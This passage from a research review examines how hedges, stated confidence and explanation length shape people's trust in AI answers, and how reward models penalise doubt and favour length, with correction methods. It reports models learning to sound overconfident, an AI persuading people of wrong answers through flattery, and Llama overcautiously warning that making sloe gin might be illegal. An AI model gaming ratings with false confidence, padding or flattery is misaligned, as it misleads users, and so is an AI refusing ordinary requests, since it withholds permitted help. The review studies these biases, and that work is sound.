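| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. A precise description helped them notice when the piece didn't match the instruction. In the third version, the researchers, who knew the correct piece, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. People accepted 34% of those hedged moves, compared with 59% of the same moves with only the description. The messages differed in length by about one word on average, so length can't explain the drop.

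No real system can identify which of its answers are wrong. So for the fourth version, Poelitz and colleagues had the model estimate how likely each available piece was, and added the same hedge whenever the probability was spread over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges marked wrong moves hardly better than random placement would have.

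Acceptance still fell when a move came with a hedge, from 57% to 41% for wrong moves and from 87% to 49% for correct ones. The second drop rests on only 13 moves, and the researchers report it descriptively, without a separate test. But it suggests that a hedge can reduce acceptance of a correct answer more than that of a wrong one. The description had already made people suspicious of many wrong moves, so acceptance had less room to fall.

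Poelitz and colleagues summarise the medical experiment as showing that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. This fits the comparison within each group, where accuracy hardly differed between hedged and unhedged answers, but not the comparison between groups, where first-person hedges raised accuracy by nearly nine points.

### When confidence counts against an answer

A confident judgment can also meet more resistance than a tentative one. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read personal accounts of events such as car accidents and operations and judged whether each was true. A fictional AI lie detector first rated each account on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants then gave their own rating on an identical slider. The more confident the AI was, the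 further their ratings were from its own, especially when it accused someone of lying.

Part of this result comes from the slider. If people always moved halfway from the midpoint to the AI's position, they would end up 5 points from a tentative −10 and 20 points from a confident −40, even though the confident judgment had moved them four times as far. A larger distance therefore doesn't by itself mean that people reject the AI's judgment more.

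Although the slider is symmetrical, the results differed between accusations and judgments of honesty. When Loconte and colleagues ignored the direction of the differences, their size grew with the AI's confidence when it accused the speaker of lying, but stayed about the same when it believed the speaker. People seem to have resisted confident accusations in particular. The researchers suggest that people normally assume honesty and know that a false accusation is harmful. Many participants also overrated their own ability to spot lies.

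This resistance made people's decisions worse. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the more accurate version of the AI scored 0.90 alone, and people who saw its judgments scored 0.76. This AI expressed its confidence as a position on a scale, so the result may not carry over to phrases such as "I'm certain". The result does show that the effect of confidence depends on what the answer claims, since naming a capital city, for example, has no such social consequences.

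### Is it a mistake to mark doubt down?

It makes sense for someone who can't check an answer to rate it lower for expressing doubt, if models hedge more when they are wrong. They generally do, but only slightly. In the trivia researchers' tests of nine models from 2023, answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing, and recorded the hedges that the models used without being asked. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time.

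A rater who knows only these error rates would do better to choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one. If the errors are independent, the unhedged answer alone is correct in 0.598 × 0.640 = 38% of pairs, and the hedged answer alone in 0.402 × 0.360 = 14%. When exactly one answer is correct, choosing the unhedged one is therefore right about 73% of the time, but a rater who always does this will pick a wrong, assertive answer in the other 27%.

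But the absence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. A randomly chosen wrong answer was worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen correct one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half. If wording were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50%. Half of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, which makes errors more common than in ordinary use.

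How well an answer's wording indicates its accuracy varies by model and method. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports the accuracy of claims that two models presented as their own knowledge. For Qwen, claims with words such as "confident" were correct 80% of the time, those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28%, and those with no such words 59%. A user would be right to distrust Qwen's hedged claims, but wrong to treat its plain claims as equal to its confident ones, as the trivia players did. By contrast, Rathi and colleagues found that two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever degree of certainty they expressed.

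People can also be wrong to discount tentative advice. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes tasks in which an AI was usually better than people. Participants relied too little on its advice when its stated confidence was accurate. When the researchers exaggerated that confidence, people made better decisions overall, although they sometimes accepted wrong advice as a result.

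All of this concerns people who don't know the truth. A rater who has checked the answer has no further use for the hedge as a clue, but may still want to reward honest confidence. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, shows what a consistent reward would look like. If an answer expresses confidence p, it scores 1 − (1 − p)² when it is correct and 1 − p² when it is wrong. Taking a confident answer as 95% and a hedged one as 60% gives these scores:

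| Wording | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (95%) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Hedged (60%) | 0.84 | 0.64 |

A rater following this rule lowers the score a little when a correct answer expresses doubt and raises it a lot when a wrong answer does. Lowering the score for every hedge therefore breaks the rule. We can't tell from the preference counts whether raters do this, because Zhou and colleagues didn't record which texts were accurate.

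### A hedged correct answer against an assertive wrong one

No published experiment appears to have asked raters to choose between a hedged correct answer and an assertive wrong one. The closest is probably the test by Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, but there the honest text was an admission of ignorance rather than an answer.

The medical and puzzle experiments allow an indirect comparison because both include right and wrong answers, each with and without hedging. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of answer. For the medical questions, accepting means giving the same answer as the AI.

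| Experiment and hedge | Correct, unhedged | Correct, hedged | Wrong, unhedged | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first-person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Medical, impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |
| Puzzle, model's own uncertainty | 72% | 49% | 62% | 41% |

For the medical questions, people accepted hedged correct answers more often than unhedged wrong ones, by 33 percentage points with first-person hedges and 16 with impersonal ones. In the puzzle, people accepted unhedged wrong moves more often than hedged correct ones, by 13 points. The hedges seem to have caused this reversal, because other participants who saw the same moves with descriptions but no hedges accepted 87% of the correct moves and 56% of the wrong ones.

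Much of the difference is probably due to whether people could check the answers. Almost everyone in the medical group without AI answers searched the internet. That group matched the AI's correct answers 78% of the time and its wrong ones 35% of the time without seeing them, so much of the correct answers' advantage came from people's own research. The puzzle participants had only a conversation to read. A crowd rater with a few minutes and no strong reason to search probably falls somewhere between the two groups.

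Raters in both experiments also saw only one answer at a time. If they saw two conflicting answers side by side, they might look up the fact and find the error, but the comparison could equally make the hedge stand out more. A direct test would need correct and wrong versions of each answer, each with a hedge, a strengthener or neither. Raters would choose between them both with and without a search engine.

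## Do longer explanations make readers accept wrong answers?

Readers seem to accept wrong answers slightly more often when the answers include an explanation, but it is less clear how much a longer explanation adds to this effect. In one experiment, adding a paragraph of explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 83%. In a study of three models, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were correct. Only one study reports how often readers caught errors at different explanation lengths, and it is too small to settle the question.

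These studies measure belief instead of preference. Someone who gives a wrong answer an 80% chance of being right has been misled, whereas someone who votes for a long wrong answer, as in Wu and Aji's experiment, may have noticed the error. Researchers can also check whether people trust a model too much by comparing their stated probabilities with the share of answers that are correct. But asking about accuracy makes people think about it, which a hurried rater giving a quality score might not do.

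### Confidence and the length of an explanation

In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 and had 301 participants, according to UC Irvine (2025), where the study was done. Each participant judged 40 answers.

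GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school physics to professional exams, while GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so they had to judge them mainly by the explanations.

The researchers compared people's confidence with each model's internal certainty, using two measures. Calibration error sorts the judgments into bands by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

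calibration error = sum over bands of (share of judgments in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|.

If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are correct, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the models' default explanations.

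| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also trusted the answers too much. In an earlier version of the study, they gave GPT-3.5's answers an average 77% chance of being correct and PaLM 2's 75%, but the models had answered only about 55% and 50% of the sampled questions correctly.

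The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o answered only 63% of the sample correctly, compared with 85% of a broader set. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone. PaLM 2, however, did about as badly on the full set of questions as on the sample.

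Some explanations contained mistakes that a reader could notice without expert knowledge. One question asked which of four chemical compounds had the wrong name. GPT-3.5 chose the one labelled "iron(III) nitrate" but gave that same name as the correction, explaining that the correct name was iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied stated certainty and length together. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. In the earlier version, which had only long and short explanations, GPT-3.5's long explanations averaged 770 characters and its short ones 227.

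People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The Bayes factor was 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, and over 100 for the difference between short explanations and none. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size, so a factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none.

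Longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was close to guessing for both lengths that Steyvers and colleagues compared (0.54 and 0.57). If average confidence rises while discrimination stays this low, readers must have become more confident in wrong answers as well as correct ones.

Length probably affects readers' confidence much less than stated certainty does. In the earlier version, which had about 40 participants for each model, explanations that said "not sure" lowered average confidence by about 25 points from the default explanations, to 52% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. Length made no detectable difference for GPT-3.5, and for PaLM 2 it mattered only in the "not sure" explanations. The effect of length became clear in the final version, which had more participants and a third model.

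The experiment also doesn't isolate length, because the models wrote each explanation separately. When GPT-3.5 had to explain briefly why it was unsure of an answer about colliding carts, it wrote that a different option was correct. The long version returned to the original answer and gave reasons for it. A reader could reasonably have less confidence in the short version because of its content rather than its length.

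### Wrong answers with and without an explanation

The clearest figures on wrong answers come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the experiment with hedged medical answers. The team recruited 308 people on Prolific and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer to each question was correct or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

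The researchers had ChatGPT write the paragraphs, arguing for the correct answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. They made the versions without an explanation by deleting everything after the opening sentence. This controls the comparison much more tightly than asking a model for a long and a short answer, but it tests the effect of including an explanation rather than the effect of its length.

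The table shows how often people gave the same final answer as Theta.

| Added to Theta's answer | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation probably makes people accept wrong answers more often, though not by much. Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. With sources, it raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. By a rough calculation, the 4.6-point increase is only about 1.4 standard errors, but the average of the two increases for wrong answers, 6.7 points, is about 2.8.

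When answers came without explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible already. That left less room for an explanation to increase acceptance of wrong answers. The effect could be larger when people start with no opinion.

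Sources had a different effect, raising acceptance of correct answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of chatbots' sources.

Other experiments have found smaller effects on wrong answers, or none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that chance could easily produce. But this 2.3-point drop is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' estimate of 6.7 points, which has a plausible range of about 2 to 11.

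*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when these came with explanations, and that much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs confirmation.

The findings on confidence are also mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw an explanation after the AI's prediction, but their decisions became no more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found practically no difference in confidence between people who saw one of two kinds of explanation and people who saw none, with averages of 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a 1-to-7 scale.

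### Detail combined with tone

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how detail, which usually comes with length, affects belief and whether the effect depends on tone. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and statements of opinion on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%, before and after reading an AI response to each one.

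Responses with little detail had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while detailed responses had at least two of each. Both kinds came in three tones: hedged (low confidence), plain (medium confidence) and strengthened with phrases such as "undoubtedly" (high confidence).

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's position:

shift = a × (second rating − first rating),

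where a is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. They also counted reversals, in which the slider crossed the midpoint. Someone who moves from 40% to 65% after the AI supports a claim has shifted by 25 points and reversed their view.

In the statistical model, detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than less detailed ones did, and multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 2.4. Both estimates strictly apply only to hedged responses, which the model uses as its baseline, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of detail differed with tone. The paper prints the same average shift, 11.6, for both levels of detail, which must be a misprint.

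| Tone | Average shift towards the AI |
|---|---|
| Low confidence (hedged) | 10.6 |
| Medium confidence (plain) | 15.6 |
| High confidence (strengthened) | 13.2 |

Detailed responses in a plain tone moved beliefs most. Highly confident responses shifted beliefs more than hedged ones, but only plain responses produced significantly more reversals than hedged ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence makes a response less persuasive, but they don't report a direct comparison of plain and highly confident responses. A rough calculation from their estimates puts the difference in belief shifts at about two standard errors, so the advantage of a plain tone is likely but not certain. This pattern fits the finding from trivia questions that strengtheners add little to a plain statement.

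This experiment can't show whether detail makes people accept wrong answers, because the AI was always right in the fact-checking task and matters of opinion have no right answer. Moving towards a response with more evidence was therefore usually a good decision. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on fact-checking. They had probably rejected many of the AI's correct answers, so excluding them may have made the AI look a little more persuasive.

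Invented facts and citations might be just as persuasive as real ones to readers who don't check them. The participants were instructed not to consult other sources, so they couldn't have told the difference. But a false detail can also reveal that an answer is wrong, and only an experiment with wrong answers could show which effect is stronger.

### Is there a best length for catching errors?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that readers catch errors best in explanations of medium length. They gave 24 professionals 15 problems from an adapted version of the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each problem came with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion by GPT-5. Eight outputs were correct, and in the other seven the researchers left the analysis intact but planted an error in the conclusion.

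Participants judged whether each output was correct. The researchers sorted the outputs, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often participants recognised wrong outputs as wrong.

| Length | Recognised as wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

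The interval for medium outputs overlaps with both of the others, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. By a rough calculation, medium outputs are about 2.3 standard errors above short ones and 1.8 above long ones. That would be modest evidence that length matters if the groups differed only in length.

But nobody saw the same problem at two lengths. With seven wrong outputs split across three groups, the result for each length rests on only two or three problems on average, and some problems are easier than others. Suppose the medium group had two wrong outputs, and 20 of the 24 participants caught the error in one and 6 in the other. The detection rate would be 26 out of 48, or 54%, and one easy problem would have produced the whole advantage. Adding participants would not fix this, because they would all judge the same few problems.

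The statistical model allows some problems to be harder than others, but seven wrong outputs are too few to estimate how much difficulty varies. The model also doesn't account for differences between participants, although each person judged all 15 outputs and some people are more suspicious than others. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

The planted errors were also unusual because a sound analysis was followed by the opposite conclusion. A participant could have called such an output correct because most of it was. Some participants noticed the switch and mentioned it in their comments. Friedman and colleagues recommend that a future study give each problem explanations of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

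### Signs of competence, errors to spot, or fatigue

Steyvers and colleagues think people read explanations superficially and treat length as a sign that the answer is right. They cite a 2023 randomised trial by Goldberg and colleagues, in which people considered longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same. If readers treat AI explanations the same way, padding should raise their confidence in both correct and wrong answers.

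Some of the results from Theta's answers fit this account. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave explanations without sources an average of 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. An explanation also added only about 2 seconds to the average time participants spent on a correct answer and 10 seconds on a wrong one. The sample explanation about Brazil has about 80 words, which would take some 20 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Many participants may have skimmed, although an explanation could also have saved them time they would have spent thinking about an answer without one.

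But readers may respond to the reasons in an explanation rather than its length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared explanations that probably differed greatly in length. The study gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

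| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People accepted answers with the full reasoning, presumably by far the longest text, about as often as answers with a simple supporting argument. That is hard to explain if length itself persuades people. Arguments on both sides also add text, yet people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with a one-sided argument. But each difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the differences for wrong answers is reliable. Palod and colleagues conclude that supporting explanations increase acceptance whether or not an answer is correct, but in their data the increase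 is much larger for correct answers.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found that arguments persuade more than bare answers do. People were substantially more persuaded when they discussed reasoning problems with an AI for up to five minutes than when they saw only a line stating which answer was correct. When people never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they did learn the answers, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. But the conversations included more than reasons and extra length, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

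A longer explanation could also protect readers, because it gives them more chances to spot an error. The best evidence comes from a study by Kim and colleagues, in which three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

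People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it was contradictory, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore seems to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation, although people still accepted most of these answers. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

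Additional text helps readers reject a wrong answer only if it makes the error visible. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral explanations with planted errors, leaving out a necessary step hardly changed people's agreement or trust. They suggest that readers assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. Readers may likewise notice nothing wrong in a long explanation that is incorrect but consistent.

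Fatigue seems unlikely to explain why long explanations did worse than medium ones in the study by Friedman and colleagues. The longest output had 150 words, which takes just over half a minute to read, and all 15 together had about 1,200. But people may have skimmed the longer outputs, and the researchers say they can't separate length from reading time or tiredness.

If tiredness makes people less critical, they should accept more answers as a session goes on. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people shifted about 3.5 points further towards the AI's position at the end of the session than at the start. They may have been getting tired, or they may have come to trust the AI because it gave sensible answers. To find out which, researchers could show long explanations early to some people and late to others, and record how long each person spends reading.

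The effort of checking an answer may matter more than fatigue. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes in which participants saw the exit an AI had chosen, and some also saw an explanation of its route. One version listed every turn in words, while another drew the route on the maze and stopped where it would have crossed a wall. People could spot an impossible route at a glance in the drawing, but had to trace the list turn by turn. A longer chatbot answer could make errors easier to reject if it adds a calculation that readers can follow, or harder if it adds several paragraphs of unfamiliar facts to check.

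## Do models trained on such ratings learn to sound sure and write at length?

To some extent, they do. Reward models, including recent ones, give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and models tend to express more confidence after training on preferences. The evidence on length is mixed. Training with one older reward model made a small chatbot's answers about a fifth longer, but several newer reward models penalise long answers. Nearly all the direct tests used small open models, so the size of the effect in today's leading chatbots is unknown.

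### How reward models score doubt

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the open project OpenAssistant. Its developers had trained it on the four preference datasets in which Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and strengtheners. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that consisted only of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

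Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain statements and hedges predicts that the plain statement will win 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, plain texts beat hedged ones only slightly more than half the time. The reward model seems to have turned a slight human preference into an almost absolute one. But the replies contained no answer, so they were unlike anything in the training data, and a reward model's scores can be erratic on unfamiliar text.

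Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones, including the leader of a widely used ranking. They used complete answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each answer had a plain version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). A reward model that can do the task, they argue, should score the four possible answers in this order:

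correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain.

The Brier score ranks the four kinds of answer the same way. All five reward models reversed the bottom two, significantly preferring a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also often made them prefer a wrong one, and their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. This test is close to the comparison that nobody seems to have made with human raters.

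A reward model that can't identify the right answer could be using the hedge as a clue that an answer is wrong, as a person might. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) ruled this out more firmly by adding a random confidence number to each answer, which carried no information about whether the answer was good. They made two copies of an answer, gave one a confidence between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3, and compared the reward scores. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, even when the answer was the worse one in the original test pair.

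### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. If p is this direction, scaled to a length of 1, the correction is

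h′ = h − (p · h)p.

The product p · h measures how far an answer lies in the hedging direction, so subtracting (p · h)p from h removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged.

The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. After the correction, a reward model still scored the plain version higher when it could already pick out the correct answer, but now scored the hedged version higher when it had picked the wrong one, roughly as the ideal order requires. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

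A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it got right. The correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. At half strength, the correction left the second model's correlation unchanged at 0.35.

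### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave four reward models the same kind of rewritten pairs that their human raters judged. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

Some of the 39.4% disagreement rate reflects close or noisy human votes. The human majority chose the longer answer in 34% of pairs, so a model that always chose the shorter one would still have disagreed with the majority 34% of the time. People split about evenly on sycophancy, so any fixed rule would disagree with them in about half of the pairs.

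Jargon is the clearest case of a real difference between reward models and people. Always choosing the plainer answer would have gone against the human majority in only 21% of pairs, but the reward models' choices went against it in more than half. The models matched people best on structure, where their choices differed from the majority's in about 13% of pairs, because both strongly favored lists.

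### How a weak pattern becomes a strong one

Take the slight advantage of jargon in ordinary preference data, a win rate of 54.4%. Suppose a reward model learned nothing else about the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would fit the votes best by giving jargon a lead of

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18 points.

This lead describes the votes accurately when read as a probability. But if the higher-scoring answer always wins, an answer with jargon beats an otherwise equal one every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the reward models' choices this way, so a feature that raised the score only slightly could look strongly preferred.

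Training can enlarge the credit too. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, with a strength often written as β. In theory, the best response to the reward under this penalty multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by

exp(lead / β).

If the penalty β is 0.1, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of using jargon by about 6. A chatbot that used jargon in 10% of its answers would use it in 40%, even though the people whose votes trained the reward model barely preferred it. With a weaker penalty, the share would be higher.

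Real reward models also learn to score content, which can outweigh a small credit for style. But when they can't separate right answers from wrong ones, a feature that is easy to detect, such as length, may decide the score. Fein and colleagues found that on school mathematics problems, the OpenAssistant reward model did no better than chance at choosing correct answers, which averaged 171 words, over wrong ones, which averaged 184. After another model lengthened the correct answers to an average of 477 words, the reward model chose them at a high rate, although it had not become any better at mathematics.

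Several of the newer reward models made the opposite mistake. They chose the correct answer less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected. A chatbot trained with one of these models might learn to write briefly even when a question needs a longer answer.

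### Retraining on counterexamples

If reward models learn to favor a feature because it happens to be more common in preferred answers, developers can add examples in which the answer with that feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, such as jargon or extra length, and kept the new version as the rejected one.

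This lowered the average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results differed by feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The increases occurred because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, which teaches a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. That helps with jargon, which people disliked and the models had scored highly. It does harm with lists, because people liked them and the models' scores already matched that preference. Developers therefore need to know what people prefer before they decide which counterexamples to add. The retrained models scored about as well as before on a general test, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with them.

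### Do trained models write longer answers?

In the most direct test, Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BiasReducer*, 2026) trained two small chatbots with an open reward model based on Mistral 7B. They then repeated the training, changing only the reward model, which they edited to give less credit for features such as length and confidence. The table shows the average number of words per answer.

| Chatbot | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
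|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 301 | 318 | 291 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words with the original reward model and by 11 with the edited one. Both versions started from the same chatbot, so the difference must come mainly from the reward model, although a single training run can vary by chance. The extra words don't seem to have helped. Claude Sonnet 5 scored Qwen's answers 4.24 out of 10 before training, 4.29 after training with the original reward model, and 4.53 with the edited one. It also found more wordiness with the original. Llama's answers were of almost the same quality with either reward model.

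Liu and colleagues used a reward model that was especially easy to sway with style. When style favored one answer in a pair and people preferred the other, it chose the answer people preferred only 20.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the five reward models they tested. A better reward model would probably have lengthened the answers less. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the answers became more confident or more accurate, so the experiment supports a link between reward and length but not between reward and assertiveness.

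### Do they sound surer?

In an early study, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores in a different way. Llama's answers sounded more assertive than Command's at the same quality score. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama's assertiveness more than its quality.

They rightly call this evidence preliminary. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, base model and training data, any of which could affect their tone. Both also learned from human preferences, so neither shows how a model sounds without that training. The trend for each model rests on only five averages, one for each of the four style instructions and one for answers written without one.

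The same result could also mean that Llama's answers were worse at the same level of assertiveness. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, Llama's ordinary answer warned that this might be illegal and offered to discuss alternatives. A rater could easily find such an answer both assertive and useless. Excessive caution would then explain the gap between the models, even if RLHF had not made Llama more assertive than the quality of its answers justified.

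Comparing versions of the same model at different stages of training avoids some of these problems. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained with RLHF. They also compared Llama 2 base models with the finished chat models. The earlier versions used more hedges than strengtheners, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

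This fits the idea that RLHF discourages models from expressing doubt, but the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF's effect. The Llama chat models had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, and OpenAI may have changed other things between its three versions. Most of the prompts also asked the models to express how certain they were, which pushed them to choose between a hedge and a strengthener. In ordinary use, a model can avoid both. The OpenAssistant reward model scored plain statements far above strengtheners, so training on such scores should produce plain statements more often than claims of certainty. People rely on plain statements nearly as much as on strengthened ones, so plain answers could mislead them about as easily.

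Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer to a set of common-sense questions. The scores were spread out before training on preferences, but mostly near the top afterwards. This happened with both ordinary RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

They then tested whether the reward model was the cause. They retrained one to score chosen answers higher when they stated high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they stated low confidence. Chatbots trained with it matched their confidence to their accuracy better than chatbots trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished products, because the researchers controlled what changed. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's calibration error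 was 6.44 percentage points lower with the new method than with standard RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

A second method leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts each score during training:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5).

The score in this formula is for the answer without its confidence statement. An answer that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 points for stating 90% confidence, and one that scores a point below loses 0.8. No one has to label the answers as right or wrong, but the method relies on the reward model's scores to separate good answers from bad ones. A persuasive wrong answer with an above-average score would therefore earn a bonus for confidence.

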